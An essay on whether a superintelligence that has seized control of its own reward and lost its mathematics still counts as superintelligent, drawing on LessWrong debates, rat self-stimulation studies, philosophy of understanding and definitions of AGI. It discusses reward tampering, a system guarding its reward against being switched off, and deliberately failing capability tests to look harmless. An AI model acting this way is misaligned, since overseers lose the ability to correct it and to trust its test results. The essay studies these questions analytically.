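# Whether a superintelligence must keep its understanding of logic, mathematics and the basic features of the world

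## The question and where it came from

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all fields of thought. It would presumably understand mathematics, logic and the basic workings of the physical world at least as well as people do, since it could hardly have surpassed them otherwise. Whether it must keep that understanding is a separate question. Suppose a system surpasses humans in every field, and its builders steer it with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. The system is now clever enough to take control of the machinery that produces the number, and it sets its reward to the maximum. If it later no longer understands mathematics, perhaps because it erased what it knew or because the knowledge decayed from disuse, is it still a superintelligence?

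The answer depends partly on what "superintelligence" means and partly on how different kinds of knowledge depend on each other. A chess champion who forgets French is still a chess champion, because chess doesn't require French. But physics, engineering, economics and programming all require arithmetic, so a mind that lost arithmetic might lose them as well.

### The 2013 discussion

The question took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) by crazy88 and a co-author. Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose. Its central tool is the utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An ideal agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability under a given action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total. The FAQ gives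 the example of a choice between a sure million dollars and an even chance of three million or nothing. For a person with no money, the utilities of nothing, one million and three million might be 0, 1,000 and 1,500. The sure million then scores 1,000 and the gamble 0.5 × 1,500 = 750, so this person should take the million, although the gamble pays more dollars on average. The theory allows utility to depend on anything, including money, pain or the quantity of some trivial object.

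David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, objected to another of the FAQ's examples, in which a diner named Jane chooses between a safe hamburger and a risky monkfish. Pearce wrote that Jane would be irrational to pick the hamburger, because she would be discounting a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. The reply was that rationality, as LessWrong uses the word, means believing true things and getting what one wants, and that neither settles what one should want.

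The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence whose only aim is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, explained how one would work in a comment under crazy88's FAQ. It has a good model of which actions lead to which states of the world, and it always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The usual term for the first part is a world model, which means whatever in a system lets it predict the results of its actions. The system need not feel pleasure or pain. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) had already stated the general claim behind the example, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system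 can be very intelligent in this sense while having an absurd goal.

Pearce doubted that a paperclip maximiser would count as a superintelligence, since it might have no idea what agony or bliss is like. Wedrifid, another commenter, replied that it could find out if it had a reason to, but that it usually wouldn't have one, because studying the feelings of animals would take effort away from building faster rockets to claim more of the universe for paperclips. It might have a reason if somebody offered it paperclips in return for the knowledge, or if it were on a planet full of humans and had to understand them to get rid of them.

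Pearce's analogy was someone building a perpetual motion machine while supposedly being able to grasp the second law of thermodynamics, which rules such machines out. Wedrifid preferred the analogy of an engineer who designs microchips and could grasp analytic cubism if someone paid her to. The analogies differ in whether the missing knowledge would change what the system does. Anyone who really grasped the second law would stop building the machine, but learning about cubism would not change the engineer's microchips. Mathematics fits neither analogy well, because a paperclip maximiser that learned more of it would still make paperclips but would certainly make them better.

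Pearce then granted the point about motive but denied that it helped. A heroin addict may have no motive to understand anything except how to get more heroin, and a "wireheader" (a term explained below) may have no motive to understand anything except wireheading. But a paperclip maximiser or an addict who knows nothing of the experiences of other kinds of mind is "ignorant of a fundamental feature of the natural world", Pearce wrote, and hence "not superintelligent in any sense I can recognise". Pearce later reprinted the comment in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). Pearce applied the phrase "fundamental feature" to the experiences of other minds, but it can also cover anything that much other knowledge rests on, such as the laws of logic, arithmetic, basic physics and, on some views, the existence and character of conscious experience.

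One reader asked what intelligence has to do with knowing things that are irrelevant to one's values. Someone replied by asking what intelligence has to do with knowing everything about airline safety statistics and nothing else, which they described as savant ability.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence is only success at one's own goal. It is a weaker objection to the paperclip maximiser itself. A savant system is far above humans in some fields and far below them in others, and the expert on airline safety is the extreme case, with only one strength. The paperclip maximiser that Yudkowsky described would instead be superb at physics, engineering, strategy and predicting human behaviour, and would perhaps lack only an understanding of what pain feels like. To call it a savant, one would have to show either that this gap is very large or that it weakens other abilities.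 The second claim is much more natural for a system without mathematics.

Some participants suspected that the two camps were using words differently. One commenter on crazy88's FAQ observed that the local definition of superintelligence was something like high efficiency in realising one's values, "however narrow or bizarre", while Pearce's definition excluded a savant's narrow focus. The commenter thought Pearce's usage reasonable in itself. ArisKatsaris said something similar about "understanding": people who want it to include empathy and people who want it to mean modelling and predicting disagree only about the word. Pearce rejected this, holding that anyone who wants to understand what it is like to be a bat wants to know how echolocation feels, which a perfect forecast of the bat's flight leaves out. If that is right, one side has a fact that the other lacks, however "understanding"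 is defined.

### From rats to reward tampering

The idea of the wireheader in Pearce's comment comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. They found this by accident. In Olds's own account, quoted in Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999), one electrode missed its target, and the animal carrying it kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. The experimenters later kept a rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, stopped at that point every time, and never went on to the food.

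Soon the rats were switching on the current themselves by stepping on a pedal. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that when the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it by accident about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered a rewarding current, they pressed it 200 or more times in the first hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in the most effective region. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same pace. But a rat with its electrode farther forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times an hour if it had the pedal for only an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in 24 hours if it had the pedal all day, which looks like ordinary satiety.

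Rats working for the current could still learn. Olds also had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal, and they learned almost as fast as hungry rats that ran it for food. The rats running for the pedal averaged more than 100 seconds on their first run of the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the next three days. Since they had not yet received any current on those days, they must have remembered the route overnight. So the rat that stopped before reaching its food neglected the food but could still learn what it needed to reach the pedal. These experiments leave open what would happen to an animal that always had the pedal within reach and had nothing left to learn. Rats also cannot directly change their own memories, as the example system can.

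The term "wireheading" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven wrote of "wireheads", people with a wire into the pleasure centre of the brain who tend to die of self-neglect, and the word was later taken up in writing about AI. Wireheading now means getting the signal of success directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Its main form in AI is reward tampering, in which a system changes the process that produces its reward. For example, a cleaning robot's reward might come from a program that uses a camera to score the floor. The robot can raise its score by cleaning, but if it can also edit the program, it can give itself the top score without cleaning.

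Whether a system has any reason to make this edit depends on its goal. A reward maximiser aims at the reward signal itself, so the edit fully achieves its goal. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser aims at paperclips, and a false count would not further that goal. It would have reason to avoid a false count, because it may stop making paperclips if it believes it has already achieved its goal. The example system is therefore a reward maximiser. Pearce's comment rightly groups the paperclip maximiser and the wireheader as minds with narrow interests, but only the wireheader can achieve its goal just by controlling a number.

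### The word and the powers

The question about the example system combines a definitional question and an empirical one. The definitional question is whether the word "superintelligence" would still apply to the system. The empirical question is whether its other powers would survive, such as whether a system that has lost mathematics could still design a machine, forecast an election, or outwit the people who want to switch it off. These questions are separate because people can agree on everything the system can do but disagree about the word, or agree on a definition but be unsure whether the system meets it.

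The questions are related, because the facts about which abilities survive can sometimes settle whether the word "superintelligence" still applies. If losing mathematics also badly weakened the system's physics, engineering and planning, it would no longer exceed humans in virtually all fields, and it would fail almost any proposed definition. If its other abilities were unaffected, it would have a single gap, which "virtually all" was presumably meant to allow. Bostrom leaves room for this, remarking that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. The definitional question becomes hard only when the system's abilities mostly survive, which is a reason to examine how they depend on one another before arguing over the term.

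Losing an understanding also differs from never having had it. Pearce's paperclip maximiser never knew what pain is like, so if it could gain its powers at all, they do not depend on that knowledge. The example system did have mathematics, and very probably needed it to gain its powers. After losing mathematics, it may keep much of what mathematics gave it, such as finished designs, working software and habits of planning, just as a bridge stays up after its engineer has forgotten calculus. But even if a superintelligence could exist without ever understanding pain, it would not follow that a superintelligence could lose arithmetic.

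They also differ in what the system can judge. A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out that a paperclip maximiser cannot choose to learn only useful things, because it has to examine a subject before it can tell whether the subject helps with paperclips. This is a problem for a system that dismisses conscious experience as irrelevant without ever having looked into it. A system that has already mastered mathematics knows what it would be discarding, though it might still discard it if its only aim is a number already at its maximum. Among the qualifications to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom noted a limiting case of this kind, in which a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

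This question matters for safety. Some people expect wireheading to make a dangerous system harmless. They think a machine that had taken control of its own reward would behave like the rat at the pedal and lose interest in the world. If it also gave up its mathematics, it would lack the means to do harm even if its interest returned. Others expect the machine to keep all its powers so that it can guard the reward against anyone who might turn it off. Which side is right depends on what a wireheaded system loses and what other abilities go with it. Deciding whether it still counts as a superintelligence would not settle the matter. Bostrom warned that a system can fall short of demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. Similarly, a machine that had forgotten too much to count as a superintelligence could still be able to run a weapons factory.

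## What it is to understand something, and to stop understanding it

A system that loses mathematics stops understanding it, but people mean different things by "understand". One commenter in the 2013 discussion separated three senses. In the first, to understand something is to be able to model it accurately and predict what it will do. The second adds knowing what the relevant experience is like, and the third adds caring about it. For example, a doctor who can predict how a patient with a kidney stone will behave and which drug will help understands the pain in the first sense. A doctor who has also had a kidney stone understands it in the second sense, and one who also minds that the patient is in pain understands it in the third. A torturer who once had a kidney stone could understand the pain in the second sense but not the third.

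The commenter could accept that ordinary English includes the second sense but thought the third was a stretch. Another participant found the third natural, since people call someone "a very understanding person" when she sympathises with their troubles. ArisKatsaris was right that this disagreement is only about the word. Two people can agree that a paperclip maximiser knows what pain is like and will cause as much pain as its paperclips require, and still disagree about whether it "understands" pain.

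Other parts of the disagreement are about the world. Yudkowsky rejected Pearce's point about the bat, which applies equally to pain. In Yudkowsky's view, knowing something means narrowing down which possible state the universe is in, so a system that has fully modelled a brain in pain has nothing left to learn about the pain.

They also disagreed about whether knowing what pain is like makes a mind care about it, as Pearce thought. Shminux, another commenter, offered psychopaths as a counterexample. Pearce granted that a psychopath knows that other people suffer and can often predict them better than they predict themselves, but replied that a psychopath does not represent a victim's experience as if it were their own. Anyone who did, he said, could no more hurt the victim wantonly than hurt themselves. Shminux answered that a designer could keep the model of a suffering human in a separate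 compartment, where it would inform the system's plans without changing its goals. Evidence about how minds work could settle this, unless Pearce counts every mind that remains unmoved as one that has failed to represent the pain fully. In that case his claim is true by definition, and the disagreement is again about what the word means.

Mathematics has little to do with the second and third senses. Numbers don't suffer, and the closest we come to knowing what mathematics is like is probably the flash of insight. A student can check every step of a proof and accept the theorem without yet finding it obvious why the theorem had to be true. But the feeling of insight is poor evidence of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an argument by the philosopher Henk de Regt that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It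 also reports the psychologist Frank Keil's view that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't. The example system must therefore lose understanding mainly in the first sense, unless there is more to understanding than prediction and experience.

### Prediction and grasping why

Many philosophers think understanding is more than knowing isolated facts. A person can know it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding, on the view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a grasp of how things depend on one another. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares this grasp to a map with movable parts, on which one can give any variable a new value and work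 out what happens to the rest. Someone with this grasp of a thing can answer what-if questions about it.

Being told the reason for something may not be enough to understand it. Alison Hills, another philosopher, gives the example of a person who accepts on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. This person may have only a dim sense of how owing help to the needy makes giving to charity right. Hills argues that to understand the connection, they must be able to reason with it and draw further conclusions. Similarly, a pupil who has only memorised that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees lacks the understanding of one who can work out from this that the angles of a five-sided figure add up to 540 degrees.

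Some philosophers don't think this takes a special ability. In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), Grimm quotes Peter Lipton's view that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan points out that plain knowledge takes ability too, since a driver knows that a light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. If the example system can no longer work out what would follow if things were otherwise, it has lost some understanding on either view. The philosophers disagree only about whether it has lost knowledge or something more.

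Some machines already predict well without this kind of grasp. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in many solar systems. Its predictions were accurate, but when the researchers tested whether it extrapolated from the quantities used in Newton's mechanics, they found little sign that it did. They compare it with Kepler's model of the planets, which gave nearly perfect orbits but could not explain them and did not extend to other problems. Newton's laws yielded Kepler's orbits and a great deal else. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that gravitational forces did not appear in the network's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data, tokens being the small units into which such networks divide their data.

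This network was tiny by current standards, so larger systems may not share its lack of Newtonian mechanics. Still, the result shows that accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a system understands what causes the events it predicts. The example system might keep a network like this one and erase the rest of its knowledge of physics. Its forecasts would stay good, and nobody would notice the loss until the system met a new kind of problem.

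### Having an ability and using it

Suppose instead that the system erases nothing and simply stops doing mathematics. In *De Anima (On the soul)*, Aristotle distinguished three senses in which we call someone "a knower". Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because they belong to a kind that can acquire knowledge. A person who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because they can use the knowledge at will if nothing outside prevents them. A person who is at this moment recognising a letter as an A is a knower in the fullest sense. Someone who could learn grammar must be changed by instruction to become someone who has learned it, but they need no further change to use it. Aristotle thought it absurd to say that builders are "altered" when they build.

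He also compared sleep to knowledge that someone possesses but isn't using. By this standard a sleeping mathematician knows mathematics, and so does one who is awake but thinking about something else. Modern philosophers make a related distinction between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, but only the general ability when miles from any court with no racquet. The sleeping mathematician likewise has the general ability to prove theorems but not the specific ability.

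The example system may still be able to do mathematics even if, unlike a sleeping mathematician, who usually wakes up, it never calculates again. Abilities seem to be like fragility, which a glass can have all its life without ever breaking. On a traditional analysis, a person is able to do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply a version of this to machines in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Reliably" allows for occasional failures, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt. On this account, a machine that never calculates again can still do mathematics, as long as its attempts would reliably succeed.

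One difficulty with this answer comes from an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. A reward maximiser whose reward is already at the maximum might be in a similar position if nothing could move it to calculate. One could say that it has the ability but cannot exercise it, or that it has lost the ability for psychological reasons, but the difference is largely verbal. The practical question is whether some event, such as an attempt to unplug the machine, would make it calculate.

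The other difficulty comes from systems that change when they try to do something. Philosophers discuss a glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it. The glass is fragile now, though it would not break. Similarly, a system might have no understanding of mathematics now but load it from a backup the moment it was needed. This system would succeed if it tried, so the analysis implies that it already has an ability it does not yet have. Aristotle's distinction handles the case better, because until the system loads the backup, it has only the power to acquire an understanding of mathematics.

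Whether a system has lost an ability also depends on what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its central mathematical function, and treat the software around it as part of the conditions under which it runs. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with the model. If the example system erased its own arithmetic but kept a calculator program, it could still multiply if the program counted as part of it. Otherwise, it could only use the program to get multiplication done. But if the system could no longer tell when to multiply and when to divide, it would have lost an ability in either case, because a calculator does not determine which calculation a problem requires.

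### Five kinds of loss

The example system could lose mathematics in five ways, which differ in what remains afterwards. An outside tester could in principle tell them apart.

| Kind of loss | What happens to the example system | What a tester would find |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Its mathematics stays intact, but with its reward at the maximum it never calculates. | It answers correctly once it has a reason to, or once the tester activates the knowledge from outside. |
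| Deletion with the power to relearn | It erases its mathematics to free memory but keeps its ability to learn. | It fails however the tester asks, and improves with lessons. |
| Deletion without that power | It erases its mathematics and everything it could have used to learn it again. | It fails however the tester asks, and lessons don't help. |
| Senses cut off from the world | It replaces its camera and network feeds with signals of its own. | It solves any equation that reaches it, but cannot count the trucks outside. |
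| False belief put in place of knowledge | It rewrites arithmetic so that its present reward is the largest number there is. | It answers promptly and confidently, and its mistakes follow a rule. |

People tend to forget knowledge they stop using. The numbers stored in a computer do not fade by themselves, but a system that keeps learning other things may overwrite them. Overwriting them counts as deletion, even if the system never decided to delete anything.

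A system that cuts off its senses, for instance with a delusion box (an imagined device that feeds it false signals), keeps its mathematics but loses the means of applying it to the world. Aristotle's account of knowledge and perception explains how this is possible. People can use their knowledge whenever they wish, because what they know is general and in a sense already within them, but they can perceive a thing only when it is there. The system could therefore keep proving theorems indefinitely while receiving false signals. Those signals might also block the tester's questions, in which case the tester would have to copy the system and give the copy a working input.

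To tell disuse from deletion, the tester has to try hard to get a correct answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar distinction for present-day networks. A capability is latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering (adjusting the network's internal activity while it runs), and absent if the network would need training to acquire it. Steering might work even on a system that, like Lehrer's man, no offer or threat could move. The tester should also ask many questions of the same sort because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, a model can fail a single item when the wording is ambiguous or the scoring program misreads its answer.

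Giving the system lessons also helps to distinguish the two kinds of deletion, although less clearly. If it improves, it had the power to relearn. If it doesn't, the lessons may have been bad, so a tester can only become more confident that the power is gone as more good teaching methods fail. A system that recovers all of arithmetic in a second has probably found a backup, while one that masters addition before multiplication is probably learning.

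A loss of understanding is easiest to miss when it takes the form of a false belief. Harding and Sharadin use the addition of two-digit numbers as a simple example of a capability with a clear test, which is to check each answer against the true sum. The system in the last row of the table might pass this test perfectly, because its arithmetic goes wrong only near one enormous number. Asking it to add one to that number would expose the error. Asking it whether it understands arithmetic would not help, since it would sincerely say yes. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the general problem with Kevin, who says he can spot forged Ming vases. Testing him on vases from another dynasty shows little about that ability unless the two kinds are alike.

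To look harmless, a system might also fail tests on purpose, which from outside would resemble deletion. A tester who suspects this can examine the system's internal states. Harding and Sharadin allow that a test of a capability may concern these states as well as a model's output. If the correct sum appears in them while the system gives a wrong answer, the system has not lost arithmetic.

### What makes a feature fundamental

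Pearce complained that the paperclip maximiser was ignorant of something fundamental. Many people would say the same of a system without arithmetic, but few would say it of a system that had forgotten the map of Paris. A feature of the world could be fundamental because much other knowledge depends on it, or because it holds everywhere, and either criterion might explain the difference.

Arithmetic meets both, since many other fields require it and seven trucks and five trucks make twelve everywhere. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, also holds everywhere as far as anyone knows, but less depends on it. Chemistry and refrigeration need it, while law, history and most of pure mathematics do not. Even engineering depends on it less than it seems to, because people built working steam engines for more than a century before anyone stated its laws, though engineers who know those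 laws build better ones.

The map of Paris fails on both counts. It does support some real understanding, since someone who knows Paris well can work out a new route when a bridge closes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example, a map of Midtown Manhattan, to show how a representation lets the mind grasp how streets and landmarks relate. Such understanding is worth more than knowing the name of the 589th person in the 1971 Dallas phone book, the encyclopedia's example of a fact that nobody wants. A Paris taxi driver's whole trade may depend on the map. But almost nothing else does, so a system that surpasses humans in every field would hardly be weaker without it.

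The existence of pain is harder to classify. If the criterion is that the feature itself occurs everywhere, pain fails, because as far as anyone knows only some animals feel it. If the criterion is only that the fact is true everywhere, the existence of pain passes, but so does the fact that Paris has a river. Pain does fairly well on the other criterion, because medicine, criminal law and ethics would make little sense to someone who had no idea that creatures suffer, though physics would be unaffected. But much of medicine might need only the ability to predict how injured creatures behave, in which case it would depend on understanding pain only in the first of the three senses.

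Pearce seems to have used a different standard in calling the distinction between the conscious and the non-conscious perhaps the most fundamental of all. By this standard, a feature is fundamental if it marks a basic division among the things that exist, even if it is rare and little other knowledge depends on it. This is a reasonable use of the word, but we can't infer what a system can do from the fact that it lacks something fundamental only in this sense.

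Dependence is the more useful of the two criteria for judging how much a loss would harm a system. The millionth digit of pi is the same everywhere, but forgetting it would do a system no harm. Holding everywhere matters because a system can't avoid the effects of forgetting something by going elsewhere. A system that forgot the map of Paris could leave the city and never need the map again, but it would need arithmetic wherever it went.

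Knowledge may be necessary for learning a skill or for continuing to use it. Many children learn to add by counting on their fingers, and as adults they could forget the method without adding any worse. But an engineer who forgot how to add could not check the load on a new bridge. Once a system has learned a skill, losing other knowledge damages that skill only if the system still needs the knowledge to use it.

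## What definitions of superintelligence say about a system that loses a field of knowledge

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to this passage. Mathematics is an intellectual activity, so the example system would stop being ultraintelligent if it erased its mathematics, even if it stayed far ahead of people at everything else. If it only stopped using its mathematics, it would still qualify, because Good's definition concerns what the machine can do.

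Good's definition is stricter than his argument needed. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But a machine that surpassed every engineer and wrote poetry badly could also start the explosion. For Good's argument, losing mathematics would matter mainly if it left the system unable to design better machines.

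### All fields, nearly all, or most

Most later definitions allow some gaps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the best-known one, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), under which an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds" human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". How large a gap this allows depends on how we count domains. A system without mathematics still exceeds humans in virtually all domains if mathematics is one of a hundred, but it lacks a good part of them if geometry, statistics, number theory and thirty other branches each count separately.

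*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This definition counts tasks instead of domains, which matters for the example system. Mathematics may be a single domain, but many tasks outside it involve calculation, such as working out a drug dose, pricing an insurance policy or scheduling trains. A system that had erased arithmetic would fail at these too, and might well fall short of "nearly all". A definition that counts tasks therefore partly reflects how much other work depends on the lost field.

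The choice between "all" and "most" can matter as much. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph above it refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers instead to "most cognitive tasks". A system that had lost arithmetic would probably fit the second description but not the first.

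The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a less demanding definition. To count as "artificial superintelligence", a system must be able to operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed humans across "most domains or tasks", and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The example system would probably still be ahead of humans in most domains after losing mathematics, and by seizing its own reward it has already gone a long way towards meeting the last condition.

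The bill also covers any AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" these characteristics. That could include a system that has erased its knowledge of mathematics, if the system can relearn it or a technician can reload it from a saved copy. The clause makes sense in a law because a developer could otherwise escape regulation by deleting a field of knowledge before an inspection and restoring it afterwards.

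*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as a superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The first requires the system to match or exceed humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or to be easy to modify so that it does. This is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at roughly the human level in all areas. Some existing systems might qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president said the company's newly released Astra model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The example system would pass the first test with or without mathematics.

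Under the second test, a system is a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The test doesn't explicitly require knowledge of any field, so losing its understanding of mathematics would disqualify a system only if the loss left it unable to disempower humanity.

### Adding up a score

Another approach is to give a system a score for each kind of task and combine the scores. Suppose there are three families of tasks: language and social reasoning, with a weight of 1/2, science and engineering, with a weight of 1/4, and mathematics, also with 1/4. The example system begins with 0.9 on each, and humans score 0.5 on each. Then the system's mathematics falls to 0.1. Its weighted average is now

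0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

which is still well above the human 0.5. Yet the system fails any test that requires it to beat humans in every family, because in mathematics an ordinary person now does far better.

With these scores, the system's average would fall below the human one only if mathematics carried more than half of the total weight. This assumes that the other two scores stay at 0.9, which is a large assumption because one of them covers science and engineering. If losing mathematics lowered both of them to below about 0.63, the average would fall below 0.5. Whether other abilities would decline that much is a factual question, which can't be settled by choosing different weights.

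*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme of this type. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with tests adapted from human psychology. The tests cover ten abilities worth 10% each, including general knowledge, reading and writing, memory, vision and speed. Mathematics is one of the ten, with 2% each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Reasoning is another, with 4% for induction, 2% each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and 1% each for planning and adaptation. A system must score 100% to count as AGI.

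If the example system starts at 100% and erases its mathematics, it loses the 10% for mathematics and another 1% for the speed of its arithmetic. That leaves 89%, so it is no longer an AGI. But Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to greatly exceed humans in only "virtually all" domains, so the same system could still be superintelligent. Together, the two definitions allow a superintelligence that isn't generally intelligent, which few people would expect.

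The weights also take little account of how much depends on each ability. Deduction counts for 2%, the same as knowledge of history, so a system that forgot all of history would lose as many points as one that could no longer draw a conclusion from its premises, though the second would be far more disabled. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total can hide this kind of failure. They point out that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing new memories would be severely impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also criticizes the equal weights, because a system can earn 9 points for processing speed while being unable to retain anything new from one session to the next.

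Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using the ordinary average because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He instead raises each score to an adjustable power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. This gives the ordinary average when p is 1, and low scores count for more as p falls. At p = 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula, at p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

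The choice of average changes the verdict in the three-family example, even with the weights unchanged:

| Way of combining the scores | Example system without mathematics | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Fourati recommends averaging the results over the range from p = −1 to p = 1. In this example that gives about 0.51, so the system would be almost exactly level with humans. On any of these measures except the ordinary average, it would be hard to argue that the system "greatly exceeds" humans.

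Fourati penalises weak points on the grounds that abilities depend on one another, so a missing one holds back the rest. If this is true of mathematics, losing it should already lower the system's scores for science and engineering. Penalising the system again for an uneven profile would count the same harm twice. The stricter averages are more useful when the tests for other fields are too easy to show how much the system's abilities in those fields have declined.

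### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid lists of fields altogether. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, possibly with some randomness. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with each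 extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

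The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would have more universal intelligence than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, has the highest score, but no real computer could run it. The scale has no threshold for superintelligence, so to apply the formula we have to assume that a superintelligence is an agent whose Υ is far higher than a human's.

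Legg and Hutter's formula gives the most weight to environments with very short descriptions, and many of these reward an agent for noticing a simple pattern. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. A system's score could therefore fall a great deal if it lost the ability to count, compare or continue a sequence, but would hardly fall if it forgot the theory of elliptic curves. Some mathematics thus counts as more basic than the rest, even though no term in the formula stands for mathematics.

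But this result depends on the weights, which are open to dispute. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the computer can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, there is no obvious reason to give simple patterns more weight than difficult theorems.

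The formula also gives an odd result for a system that has seized control of its own reward. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Every strategy is perfect there, including doing nothing, and misunderstanding the surroundings does no harm if the mistakes don't affect the reward. The example system has created roughly this situation for itself. But Υ depends on how the system would do in every environment, so a tester would have to put it in others. If it ignored the rewards there because it was still supplying its own, it would sit idle and score no better than any other idle agent, even with its mathematics intact. If the tester first reconnected it to the outside reward, it would score as highly as ever. Legg and Hutter would probably accept the low score. They allow that an agent with no objective might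 be intelligent in some abstract sense, but consider such intelligence "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence".

### Intelligence as efficient learning

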